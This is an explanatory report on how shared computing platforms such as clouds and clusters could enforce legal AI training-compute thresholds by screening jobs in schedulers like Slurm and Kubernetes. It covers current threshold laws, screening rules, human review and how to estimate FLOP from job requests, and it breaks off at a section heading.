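# Enforcing compute thresholds by screening jobs on shared computing platforms

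## What are compute thresholds, jobs and shared computing platforms?

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which a legal rule applies to an AI model or its developer. Several governments use such thresholds to identify the most advanced models. Many people who need large computers do not own them and instead use a shared platform, which is hardware that many users access through one operator. Examples include commercial clouds, university clusters and national supercomputers.

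Before a platform runs a job, its software checks the request, for example against the user's remaining budget. Job screening would add a compute threshold check at the same point. The platform would flag, hold for human review, or refuse any job that could help push a model over the legal threshold. Researchers have proposed parts of this scheme and many of the components exist, but there is no public record of a platform enforcing an AI compute threshold this way.

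### Why laws count operations

A modern AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a program works through a lot of data and adjusts the weights a little at each step. Inference is the use of the trained model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist mainly of huge numbers of additions and multiplications, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), while the thresholds for models are set in total FLOP, regardless of how quickly the developer reaches them.

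Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. A reasonable figure for the utilisation of a large training run (the share of the peak rate that it achieves) is 40%. At that rate, one chip would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 30,000 chips working together would need a little over three months. Crossing a threshold of that size therefore requires access to a data centre.

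Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers for several reasons. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) identifies three properties of computing hardware that data and algorithms lack or have only weakly: outsiders can detect it, its owner can exclude people from it, and anyone with the right records can measure how much of it a project used. The European Commission says the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was meant to capture the most advanced models, which cost tens of millions of euros to train. A developer can also estimate a training run's operations before the run begins, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities needs a model to test. Whether the number of operations tracks risk is disputed.

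California wrote some of these considerations into its statute. A state department must review the definition of a covered model every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outside parties can verify the result. Platform operators are obvious candidates to do this verification, though the statute does not name them.

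### The thresholds now in law

As of early December 2026, these laws use a training-compute threshold:

- The EU AI Act, at 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text as it stood in July 2026, a general-purpose model that passes this cumulative total carries a presumption of "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can amend the number. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, the date in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*.
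- California's SB 53, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) obliges developers of such models to publish a transparency report with each new one and to report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.
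- New York's RAISE Act, also at 10^26. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, largely follows California's but forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.
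- Illinois's SB 315, at 10^26. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* records. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the safety-framework duties and a yearly independent audit start only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
- Connecticut's SB 5, at 10^26. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) describes protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers and no duty to adopt a safety framework. SB 5 covers many other AI subjects, and its provisions phase in between October 2026 and January 2028, by the account in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.
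- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists training compute above 10^26 FLOP as one criterion for extra safety duties, next to state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The ministry in charge is generally holding back fines for at least a year.

The United States has no federal equivalent. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Mondaq reports that a later Trump order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models with no compute threshold and left the definition of those models to the director of the National Security Agency. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would cover developers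 who train models above 10^26 operations. It was still under revision in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

None of these laws places a threshold duty on a company for operating a computing platform. In the EU, California and New York, the duties tied to the compute threshold fall on whoever develops the model or puts it on the market. According to published summaries, the same is true in Illinois and Connecticut. South Korea's law also covers companies that offer products or services built on someone else's AI, as Shin & Kim explain, but renting out machines is a different business. A cloud company that trains its own frontier model therefore comes under these laws as a developer, but the same provisions don't require it to count, report or refuse anything when a customer trains a model on its machines.

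New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, exempts the Empire AI consortium, through which New York research institutions share an AI computing centre. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

Two details in the state laws would still help an operator that wanted to screen. In California and New York, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model and *intends* to use enough computing power to cross the threshold, so it can gain that status weeks or months before it has used that much. New York's regulator must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so an operator that receives an enormous request could look the customer up. A customer missing from the list could still be a frontier developer, because developers below the revenue threshold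 do not have to file.

The rescinded order is the one case that involved the operator. It required reports from anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster, with an interim threshold set at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. It also directed the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud providers. According to Heim and colleagues, these rules would require providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a highly capable model. When they wrote in 2024, the department had only proposed a rule. It did not cover domestic customers, a gap Heim and colleagues wanted to close.

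### The path of a job

A job is one request to run a program on stated hardware for a stated maximum time. On a university cluster or a supercomputer, software called a scheduler accepts jobs, queues them and assigns hardware to them. Slurm, an open-source program, is a common scheduler.

Before a researcher can submit a job, the operator gives them an account tied to a project, which usually has a budget in hours of processor or chip time. The researcher then writes a short script that names the project, the hardware and the time limit. For example, the script might request 64 servers with eight AI chips each for 48 hours. When the researcher submits the script, the scheduler checks the request against its rules. It may reject the job because the project has run out of hours or because the request is larger than that part of the machine allows.

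A job that passes joins the queue. Its place depends on the operator's priorities, the project's recent usage and the other jobs waiting. The wait can last minutes or days. When enough servers are free, the scheduler reserves them and starts the program. If the program is still running at the time limit, the scheduler stops it. Either way, the system records who ran the job, on what hardware and for how long.

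The time limit is the useful part for job screening. The scheduler enforces it, so the operator knows before a job starts the most hardware time it can use. A training run longer than the limit must be split across several jobs. The program saves its state to disk at intervals, and the next job resumes from the last save.

### Batch clusters and rented machines

That account assumes a batch cluster, where users can reach the computing hardware only through the operator's scheduler. The operator of such a cluster has a record of every job and can stop a job at the scheduler.

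Commercial clouds often work differently, renting customers whole machines, virtual or physical, in an arrangement called infrastructure as a service. The cloud company checks that the account is in good standing, that the request fits the customer's quota and that the machines are available, then hands them over, whether for an hour or for three years. A customer with thousands of rented machines will normally install its own scheduler, and its engineers submit their jobs to that. The cloud company records only a single long rental, which can cover a training run, ten thousand small experiments and a service answering customers' questions.

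Some clouds also sell managed training services, where the customer submits a job and the provider's software allocates the machines, much as on a batch cluster. The same platform can therefore be either kind, depending on which product the customer buys.

Job screening is easiest to install on academic and national batch clusters, but most frontier models are not trained there. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI work took place at or with "hyperscalers", the handful of companies with the largest data centres, and that some AI firms ran their own data centres or had exclusive partnerships. For a large rental, the closest equivalent to a job submission is the request for the machines or the contract behind it. A check at that point happens before any training, but it can only be based on the size and length of the rental.

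### The job, the account and the hardware

An operator or a government could put a control at any of three points, and proposals in this field often mix them.

A control on the job acts on a single request at submission, so it can stop work before any computation happens. By itself, it keeps no record of earlier jobs, so if a developer splits a run into two hundred jobs, each one looks small.

Account-level controls apply to the customer. They include know-your-customer rules, which require a provider to verify who a customer is and who controls it, as well as spending limits, quotas and proposals to apply export rules to remote access. The operator can add up all the compute an account has used, both on rented machines and in batch jobs. The weakness of these controls is in identifying developers, since one developer can open several accounts or use several platforms.

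A hardware control is a feature of a chip or server that measures, reports or limits its own use. It could work even where the developer owns the data centre and there is no outside operator to ask questions. But someone would have to supply the chip with information about whose model it is training, and changing chips takes far longer than changing a scheduler's settings.

### Four roles for the operator

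Heim and colleagues examine what an operator might do at these points. Most later discussion of the cloud as a regulatory intermediary can start from their paper. They compare compute providers with airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding when the rules require it, and with banks under money-laundering law. They give the provider four roles.

As a securer, the provider protects models, data and the buildings that house them against theft and attack. As a record keeper, it keeps high-level information about who used how much computing power, most of which it already collects for billing. As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity, the kind of work, or whether a model's reported training compute matches what the machines did. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws access when a customer breaks the rules. Reporting to a government is separate from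 these four roles, because a provider can keep records for years and hand them over only when legally required.

Job screening draws on three of these roles. Comparing a request with a threshold is verification, which depends on records of earlier jobs, and holding or rejecting the job is enforcement. A platform could instead log or flag large requests but let them all run. This would require much less of the operator, and a wrong flag would harm a researcher far less than a wrong rejection.

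One argument for enforcing thresholds through compute providers is that there are few of them. Each serves many AI firms, and far fewer providers can host frontier training than there are banks, so a regulator would have few counterparts to deal with. Heim and colleagues present this approach as a conceptual model, not a finished policy blueprint. The hardest case is a company that both runs the data centre and trains the model. They want internal use to count like any customer's, so that a firm cannot escape screening by declining to call itself a customer. That closes the loophole in the rules, but the firm would then be screening its own jobs, which is a weak check.

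## How could a platform check a job before it starts?

A platform could build the check into the job scheduler it already runs. Common schedulers let operators run their own code when a user submits a job, and many operators already use this to refuse jobs for reasons unrelated to AI law. They would still need a rule for counting operations and a procedure for jobs that a script cannot decide on.

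### The submit script in Slurm

In Slurm, a central program called the controller receives every request. Before it queues a job, it can pass the request to a short script that the operator has written, usually in the programming language Lua. According to the *Job Submit Plugin API*, the official documentation from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, the script receives the details the user supplied and can log them, change them, or reject the job and send the user a message. The controller calls the script for every submission command, so users can't avoid it by switching commands.

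The script receives the request before Slurm fills in default values. If the user gave no time limit, the field is empty, and the script can refuse the job until the user states one. Slurm includes a plugin that does this. To calculate the most computation a job could perform, an operator needs at least the time limit and the number of chips.

A second function checks changes to jobs that users have already submitted. Without it, a user could submit a one-hour job and then ask for a hundred hours. Requests for more time are routine. A policy from the Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC, 2021) describes users who underestimate the time they need and later ask staff to extend a running job. The function receives both the requested change and the job's current record, so the operator can apply the same rule to the new total.

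Speed is the main constraint, because the controller runs one copy of the Lua script at a time and most of its other work stops until the script finishes. SchedMD therefore tells operators to make the script as quick as possible. The script has time to multiply two numbers and compare the result with a limit, but not to wait for a person to read a document. For slower checks, the script would have to put the job on hold for a separate program or a member of staff to release. The second function would then have to stop users from releasing their own jobs.

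Slurm can also run a check on the user's side, before the request reaches the controller. SchedMD's *cli_filter Plugin API* recommends this for slow policy checks but warns that a user can switch it off by supplying a different configuration file. The operator should therefore repeat the check on the server. A user-side check could still help honest users, for example by prompting them for missing information.

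Customers who can edit the submission script can also delete a threshold check from it. TensorWave, a commercial cloud, rents out clusters with Slurm installed and lets the customer's own administrators write the script. The sample in TensorWave's *Job Submission Lua Plugin* denies any job that does not request eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) per server. Slurm accepts only one Lua script but can use several submit plugins at once, so a provider like TensorWave could add its own compiled plugin to run the check. This would work only if the customer had no access to the controller's configuration.

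### Limits on chips, time and chip-minutes

Slurm also has built-in limits that need no script. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, an operator can cap the number of chips in a job, its running time, or the product of the two in chip-minutes. A job that reserves 512 chips for 48 hours uses about 1.5 million chip-minutes. The operator can attach these limits to a user, an account or a class of service.

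Slurm can also cap the total chip-minutes that a group uses across its past, present and future jobs. This cap is Slurm's closest equivalent to a compute threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 4.2 billion minutes of H100 time. An operator could set the cap at some fraction of that figure as a crude threshold control, without writing any code.

To enforce a compute threshold with Slurm, the operator would have to put the usage cap on a class of service and turn off the decay of recorded usage for that class. Slurm normally reduces recorded usage over time, because the record exists mainly to share the machine fairly. On one university cluster, usage has a half-life of two days, according to the University of Chicago's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy*. At that rate, a project that kept the same number of chips busy for 96 days would never show more than about 2.9 days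 of use.

A platform that screens jobs also needs Slurm's "safe" option, because screening is meant to decide before any computation happens. With the option on, Slurm starts a job only if the group's remaining allowance covers the job's full time limit. Without it, Slurm starts a job as long as the group is under its cap, then kills the job when the group reaches the cap.

By default, a job that exceeds a limit waits in the queue, but the operator can configure Slurm to reject it at submission instead. Otherwise, the user may be left with a job that will never run. According to OSC's *Scheduling Policies and Limits*, staff at the Ohio centre commonly find such jobs because users have asked for more than the hardware can supply.

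Users can also get around Slurm's limits on particular chips. If an operator limits a user to one GPU of a named model, Slurm does not apply the limit when the user requests two GPUs without naming a model. SchedMD calls this a design limitation and publishes a submit script that closes the loophole by rejecting requests that don't name a model. A threshold check needs the chip model anyway, because an H100 can perform far more operations in an hour than an older chip.

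Even with these measures, a project can reach the cumulative cap without training a large model, because the cap counts all reserved hardware time, including time spent on physics simulations and time when chips sat idle. Reaching the cap is a reason to ask the project questions.

### The same controls in Kubernetes

Many commercial platforms use Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers (programs packaged with the software they need) across many servers. Its counterpart to the submit script is the admission controller, code that intercepts a request after Kubernetes has confirmed who the user is and what they may do, but before it stores the request. Some admission controllers can change a request, while others can only accept or refuse it. If any controller refuses a request, the request is rejected, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

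An admission controller can also consult an outside service, so an operator could keep the screening rule and its records on a separate server. One built-in controller, which is off by default, sends the names of a job's containers to such a service and receives a yes or no. The operator has to choose what happens when the service is down. Letting jobs through unchecked gives anyone who wants to evade screening a reason to attack the service, while rejecting them all means one fault stops the whole cluster. A sensible compromise would be to block only large requests during an outage.

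Kubernetes quotas are weaker than Slurm's cumulative cap because they count only current use. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* describes a limit on the number of GPUs that one team can request at the same time, and the system refuses any request that would exceed it. But a team with a quota of four GPUs can keep all four busy for years, so an operator would have to keep its own running total.

Kueue, an add-on that queues jobs on Kubernetes, comes closest to what job screening requires. It first reserves capacity for a job, then waits for any extra checks the operator has set up. Kueue's *Admission Check* lists four possible states for each check: pending, ready, retry and rejected. A separate program sets the state, so a check can stay pending for as long as a human reviewer needs. The operator can limit a check to certain kinds of hardware, so that jobs on small chips skip it. Kueue stops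 a running job if one of its checks changes to "rejected", so a reviewer could withdraw an approval.

However, users must not be able to bypass the queue. Verda, a GPU cloud, supplies clusters with Kueue already installed, but jobs without a particular label bypass it. An operator that relied on Kueue for screening would need an admission controller to refuse GPU jobs that lack the label.

### Platforms already reject jobs

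Platforms usually reject jobs to bill correctly, share hardware fairly and avoid waste. North Carolina State University's cluster has ten GPU models, which it bills at different rates, so its submit script rejects any GPU request that doesn't specify a model. NC State University's *What the Cluster Does Automatically* also describes a rule for research groups that have bought their own hardware. If a member requests a GPU model that the group did not buy, the script rejects the job and lists the permitted models. The script corrects other requests without asking the user, for example by charging a job to the correct half of a group's account.

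Aalborg University's AI-LAB allows at most four GPUs per job, and at most eight GPUs and eight running jobs per user. According to the university's *Fair usage*, the per-job cap exists because many users do not know how to run a program on several GPUs and waste the extra ones. The University of Chicago offers a class of service in which no other job can interrupt the user's. It allows one job of up to two hours and immediately rejects requests that exceed this.

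Limits like Aalborg's would prevent a training run of 10^25 operations, because eight H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 99 years to complete it. A threshold check would therefore add almost nothing to the existing caps on a small academic cluster. It would matter on national supercomputers and large commercial clusters, where jobs that use thousands of chips are normal.

### What the scheduler knows at submission

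| In the request | What it tells the operator | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and number | How fast the job could compute | How much of that speed the program will use |
| Time limit | The longest the job can run | Whether another job will continue the work |
| User and account | Which project pays | Who else is behind the project |
| Script or container name | Which program starts first | What that program does |
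| Dependencies on other jobs | Which jobs must run in sequence | Links that the user did not enter |

The request does not reliably identify the model, the training data or the purpose of the work. A batch script may contain a single line that starts a program called "train", with the model's size in a separate file. In an interactive session, the user asks for machines first and types the commands later, so there may be no script to read. Dependencies between jobs are also weak evidence, because chains of jobs are common in ordinary research. The University of Florida's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance* advises users to split their work into chains so that they don't hold GPUs during steps that don't need them.

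An operator can require users to describe their jobs in more detail. *TACC* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2021), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes a platform for AI research that runs on top of Slurm. Users must submit each task with a description in a standard format, which can include the code, the other software it needs and the input dataset. A national centre could require a similar description for its largest jobs. This would give it a record to hold users to, although a dataset's name does not prove what is in it.

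Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very hard or impossible to falsify what hardware they requested and how many hours it was in use, since the provider bills for both. Names, addresses and payment details are easier to fake. A platform can therefore rely on its own records for the size of a job but has to ask the customer what the job is for.

### A screening rule

Heim and colleagues outline a process for this in four steps:

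1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model within reasonable time and cost.
2. It collects technical readings from known workloads on those configurations, such as network traffic between servers.
3. It uses the readings to define what each kind of workload looks like, either with fixed cut-offs or with a trained classifier.
4. When a customer requests or uses one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity, collects a declaration of the intended use, and checks the declaration against automated classification of the running work. It follows up where the result is unclear.

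This process works on customers and hardware configurations, so it needs some changes before a scheduler can apply it to jobs. Before a job starts, the platform can verify the customer, ask for a declaration, and compare both with its records. The rest of the process has to wait until the job is running, including the classification in the fourth step, which uses readings from the running hardware.

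A rule for a scheduler could look like this:

```
when a user submits or changes job J for project P:
    if J lacks a chip type, chip count or time limit:
        REJECT, and name what is missing
    total = estimate(J) + estimate(jobs linked to J)
    if total < review_level:
        ADMIT
    if P has no declaration that covers J:
        ASK FOR A DECLARATION
    if the declaration conflicts with the records
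       and no reviewer has cleared it:
        HOLD FOR HUMAN REVIEW
    if the declared work includes no training run above the threshold:
        ADMIT
    if P has verified proof of notification, licence or exemption:
        ADMIT
    REJECT, and name the missing proof
```

The rule requires the platform to estimate each job's operations and link related jobs, and both tasks raise problems. The review level is below the legal threshold. Setting it lower gives the platform earlier warning but means questioning more researchers.

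Suppose the threshold is the EU's 10^25 FLOP and the platform sets its review level at a tenth of that. A project submits a series of jobs, each using 4,096 H100s for 48 hours. At 40% utilisation, each job performs about 2.8 × 10^23 operations. The platform accepts the first three without questions. The fourth would take the project's total over the review level, so the platform asks for a declaration. The project would cross the legal threshold only in the 36th job, after another 64 days of computing, so there is ample time to complete the paperwork.

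The declaration should cover the whole training run, so that the user fills it in once. The user would name the developer, give the planned total of operations, including any on other platforms, and state whether the work continues from an existing model. Each job then needs only a reference number. Both schedulers have a place for one, but the platform must look the number up in its own records, because Kubernetes does not validate the notes that users attach to their jobs.

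The last condition in the rule comes from two suggestions by Heim and colleagues. Before releasing computing power for a run above the threshold, a provider could require proof that the developer has notified the government. Regulation could also require providers to withhold that power until the developer has the necessary approvals. Platforms have little to check under the laws now in force, because none provides for licensing individual training runs. The closest equivalent is New York's disclosure statement, due from January 2027. Not every developer has to file one, so the rule also accepts proof of exemption.

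### Reviewing a held job

Most holds would probably occur because a customer's declaration doesn't match the platform's records. For example, a customer might declare ten small models while the records look like one long run. Heim and colleagues expect that customers could show how they divided their computing power, much as bank clients explain a suspicious transaction when asked. A reviewer might ask for each model's settings and logs.

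The platform's support staff are well placed to review jobs first, because they know the users and can clear up simple errors. At Aalborg, staff who suspect a breach of the fair-use rules contact the user to learn more, and they terminate jobs only in exceptional cases, such as when they cannot reach the user. Support staff can also confirm that a notification exists. They are poorly placed to decide whether a legal duty applies to an unusual project, so that question should go to the regulator. Heim and colleagues want formal channels between providers and regulators for this, with a clear division of authority.

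A commercial provider has a conflict of interest, because it loses revenue when it rejects a large job. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme for companies that screen their own jobs or those of a close partner. At a minimum, the person who decides whether to hold a job should not work in sales, and the regulator should be able to inspect the decisions afterwards.

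Users can only appeal effectively if they know why the platform rejected their job. Slurm can already attach a message to every rejection, and NC State uses these messages to tell users how to fix their requests. A platform that rejects a job under a compute threshold should likewise name the missing document or the conflicting figures. This reveals something about the limits to people trying to evade them, but researchers who have made honest mistakes can't correct them otherwise. Heim and colleagues argue that any power to halt training should come with a process for appeal and corrective action. In practice, a user should be able to amend the declaration, then appeal to someone other than the first reviewer and get an answer by a set deadline.

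Deliberate deception calls for a different response. When the University of Florida began terminating jobs that left GPUs idle for an hour, some users ran fake workloads to keep the chips busy. The university now suspends such users for two weeks and requires their sponsor to take responsibility for preventing a repeat. Further violations can lead to disciplinary referral or, for external users, a permanent ban. A false declaration about a training run could carry a similar scale of penalties. The Florida case also suggests that users will work around an automated rule even when little is at stake.

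### The cost of delay

A held job in Slurm waits in the queue without occupying any chips, so the researcher bears the delay. In Kueue, a job with a pending check keeps its reserved capacity, which nobody else can use. If a review kept 4,096 chips idle for a day at $2 per chip-hour, it would waste nearly $200,000. For a long review, the operator should set the check to "retry" with a delay, which releases the capacity in the meantime.

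Repeated reviews would cause longer delays. A one-day hold on each of the 36 jobs in the example would add 36 days to a run that needs 72. The reviewer should therefore approve the declared run as a whole, and the platform should hold later jobs only if they differ from what was declared. Review can also take place during the normal wait for free hardware, so on a busy cluster it may add no delay.

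Stopping a running job is more disruptive than holding one before it starts, because the program loses all its work since the last save. At the University of Chicago, when an urgent job displaces another, the displaced program receives a warning and has five minutes to save its state before the scheduler kills the job and puts it back in the queue. A platform that found a problem mid-run could limit the loss in the same way, then keep the job on hold.

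### What the operator may inspect

A platform may be technically able to read a job's contents without having permission to do so. Slurm's submit script can read the full text of a user's batch script, along with settings that sometimes include passwords. Commercial cloud providers promise much more privacy. Heim and colleagues report that providers do not look at customers' code or data without permission, except to keep the cluster working or when the law requires it. They consider a screening scheme that required such access unacceptable. The rule above does not need it, since it uses only the request, the billing records and what the customer chooses to declare.

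Operating data lies in between. Providers already collect data on power draw and network traffic for maintenance, but Heim and colleagues argue that providers should state clearly in their terms of service how they will collect, store and use this data for compute accounting. Privacy law also applies to records about identifiable people. The EU's data protection regulation requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, so a university might not be allowed to screen jobs using records it kept for billing. Data about companies faces fewer restrictions, and most customers near a compute threshold are companies.

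No threshold law requires operators to screen jobs, so an operator that does so today has to rely on its own contracts. Providers can write conditions on AI training into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a regulator. Universities and national centres can do the same through their usage policies, some of which already reserve broad powers. For example, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) may remove any data from its systems at any time. If a cloud customer has a multi-year contract, the provider may have to wait until renewal to add a power to hold that customer's jobs.

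## How much computation can be read from a job request?

A job request contains the number of chips and the time limit, which are two of the four numbers an operator needs to calculate how many operations the job will perform. The operator can look up the third, the chip's peak rate, but has to assume the fourth, utilisation.

```
operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time
```

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula for estimating their own training compute. An operator looking at a new request has to guess the utilisation, which a developer can measure.

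If the operator sets utilisation to 1 and time to the job's time limit, the formula gives the most computation the job could perform, because the scheduler stops the job at that limit and the chips cannot run faster than their peak speed. A typical utilisation gives an estimate instead, which can be too high or too low.

Suppose a user requests 10,000 Nvidia H100s for 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds. Each chip peaks at 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, meaning it performs every multiplication.

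```
ceiling  = 10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 1.0 × 86,400 = 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP
estimate = 10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 = 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP
```

Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 12 such jobs if each used the ceiling amount of computation, or 30 if each used the estimated amount. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would take about 117 or 293. Because even a job this large is far below either threshold, the screening rule counts linked jobs together.

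### Thresholds in chip-hours

Schedulers and billing systems record chip-hours or chip-minutes, so converting the threshold once is easier than converting every job. At its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. Reaching 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 2.8 million H100-hours at peak, or 7 million at 40% utilisation. The job above would use 240,000 H100-hours.

| Chip and number format | Peak rate (10^12 FLOP/s) | Chip-hours to 10^25 FLOP at peak | Chip-hours at 40% |
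|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 8.9 million | 22 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 2.8 million | 7.0 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 1.4 million | 3.5 million |
| GB200, 16-bit | 2,500 | 1.1 million | 2.8 million |
| GB200, 4-bit | 10,000 | 0.28 million | 0.69 million |

The A100 is an older Nvidia chip and the GB200 a newer one. For 10^26 FLOP, every figure in the last two columns is ten times larger.

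*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for cloud providers to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

### Which peak rate to use

A chip's peak rate can be calculated from its design. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) calculates the H100's by multiplying its 132 processor blocks by 4,096 operations per block per clock cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second. This figure covers only the units that multiply matrices. The chip's other units can add a little, but matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models.

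A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format. Chips can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to multiply. On an H100, 8-bit arithmetic doubles the 16-bit peak. The European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, and the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends the same. A developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic could therefore reach a threshold in half the chip-hours. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed 8-bit training and estimated that 10^25 operations would take about 3.5 million H100-hours, half the 16-bit figure.

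A job request does not normally state the number format, so a ceiling on the job's computation has to assume the fastest format the chip supports. For the 10,000 H100s, this raises the ceiling to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and six such jobs could reach the EU threshold of 10^25. With 10,000 GB200s and 4-bit arithmetic, the ceiling for one day is 8.6 × 10^24, so two jobs could cross the threshold. Developers already train in 4-bit formats. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures such training against the chip's 16-bit peak and notes that utilisation calculated this way can exceed 100%. A job that did so would exceed a ceiling based on 16-bit arithmetic.

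A job's number format probably matters less for the estimate. Pedersen and colleagues monitored a training run on 6,144 GB200s that mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic but sometimes switched to 16-bit alone for debugging. Each chip performed roughly the same number of operations per second in both modes, so utilisation fell as the faster formats raised the peak. An operator that doubled its estimate for every 8-bit job would often overestimate the computation.

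An operator can also misjudge a chip's speed from its datasheet. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, but that rate applies only with sparsity, a feature that speeds up calculations by skipping some of the zeros in a model. Without sparsity, the rate is half as high. The datasheet also lists a plug-in card version of the H100, which is about a quarter slower, so the operator needs to know the exact version.

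Scientific simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, for which an H100 peaks at 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s, according to the chip specifications that Lockwood published. A ceiling based on the chip's 16-bit peak therefore overstates how much computation such a job can do by a factor of about 15.

### How much of the peak programs reach

A utilisation of 40% is closer to a target than an average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to aim for more than 40%, but explains that this is hard for large runs because chips wait for data from other chips and, when the developer has split the model into stages, sit idle at the start and end of each batch. Limits on heat and electricity also slow chips down. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 do nothing but multiply large matrices, its clock averaged only 74% of the maximum speed for the units that do this multiplication.

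Real training jobs often fall well below the 35–50% that Pedersen and colleagues consider healthy. On one commercial cluster, 608 production jobs averaged 25%. Jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%, while those on 5,888 chips averaged 14%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the steady phase of a recent training run, after optimisation, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

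At 25% utilisation, the 10,000-chip job performs 2.1 × 10^23 operations, so it takes 47 such jobs to reach 10^25. An operator that assumes 40% utilisation will therefore overcount operations more often than it undercounts them. Overcounting is the safer error for a first check. However, a well-tuned run can exceed 40%, and the Commission uses 50% in its worked examples.

A published estimate shows how much these inputs matter. Heim and colleagues write that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to perform 10^26 operations. At 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26. The figure of 60,000 would be right if utilisation were about 22%, close to what Beam's developers achieved. An operator that screened only requests for 60,000 chips or more would miss a 40,000-chip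 cluster that, at 34% utilisation, could cross the threshold in the same 90 days.

### Requested time and actual time

Users routinely ask for more time than they need, because the scheduler kills any job that reaches its limit. *SafeWall* (Xu, Papka and Lan, 2026) reports that the median job on Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, ran for 36.5% of the requested time. On MetaCentrum, the Czech national computing grid, the median was 3.5%. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) found that only about a fifth of the requested times for 7,399 jobs on a university GPU cluster were within a factor of two of the actual time.

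These errors multiply with the error in utilisation. If the 10,000-chip job ran for 36.5% of its 24 hours at 25% utilisation, it would perform about 7.8 × 10^22 operations, one-eleventh of its 16-bit ceiling.

Large training runs probably use a larger share of the time they request than the jobs in these studies, most of which were small. Half of the jobs on Theta finished within about 18 minutes, while a training run that lasts for months has to use the full time limit of one job after another. Sheinberg and colleagues found that 34% of jobs ran until the scheduler stopped them, and they note that some users planned this, including users whose programs save their progress. An operator should therefore not lower its compute estimates for the largest jobs by a general allowance for unused time.

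Operators could also predict run times from past jobs, but the predictions are often wrong. Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems*, using records of about 35 million jobs from two supercomputers, Fugaku in Japan and Eagle in the United States. If the schedulers had used the predictions as time limits, they would have cut off between 32% and 45% of jobs. Such errors would matter less for a screening system, since it would miscount a job only until the job ended. But the predictions were much worse for jobs unlike earlier ones, and a very large training run may have few precedents on a platform.

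In a simpler method that needs no prediction, the operator counts the full time limit for every queued or running job, then replaces it with the actual time when the job ends. The total is too high for a few hours or days, until the operator makes that correction.

### Counting operations while the job runs

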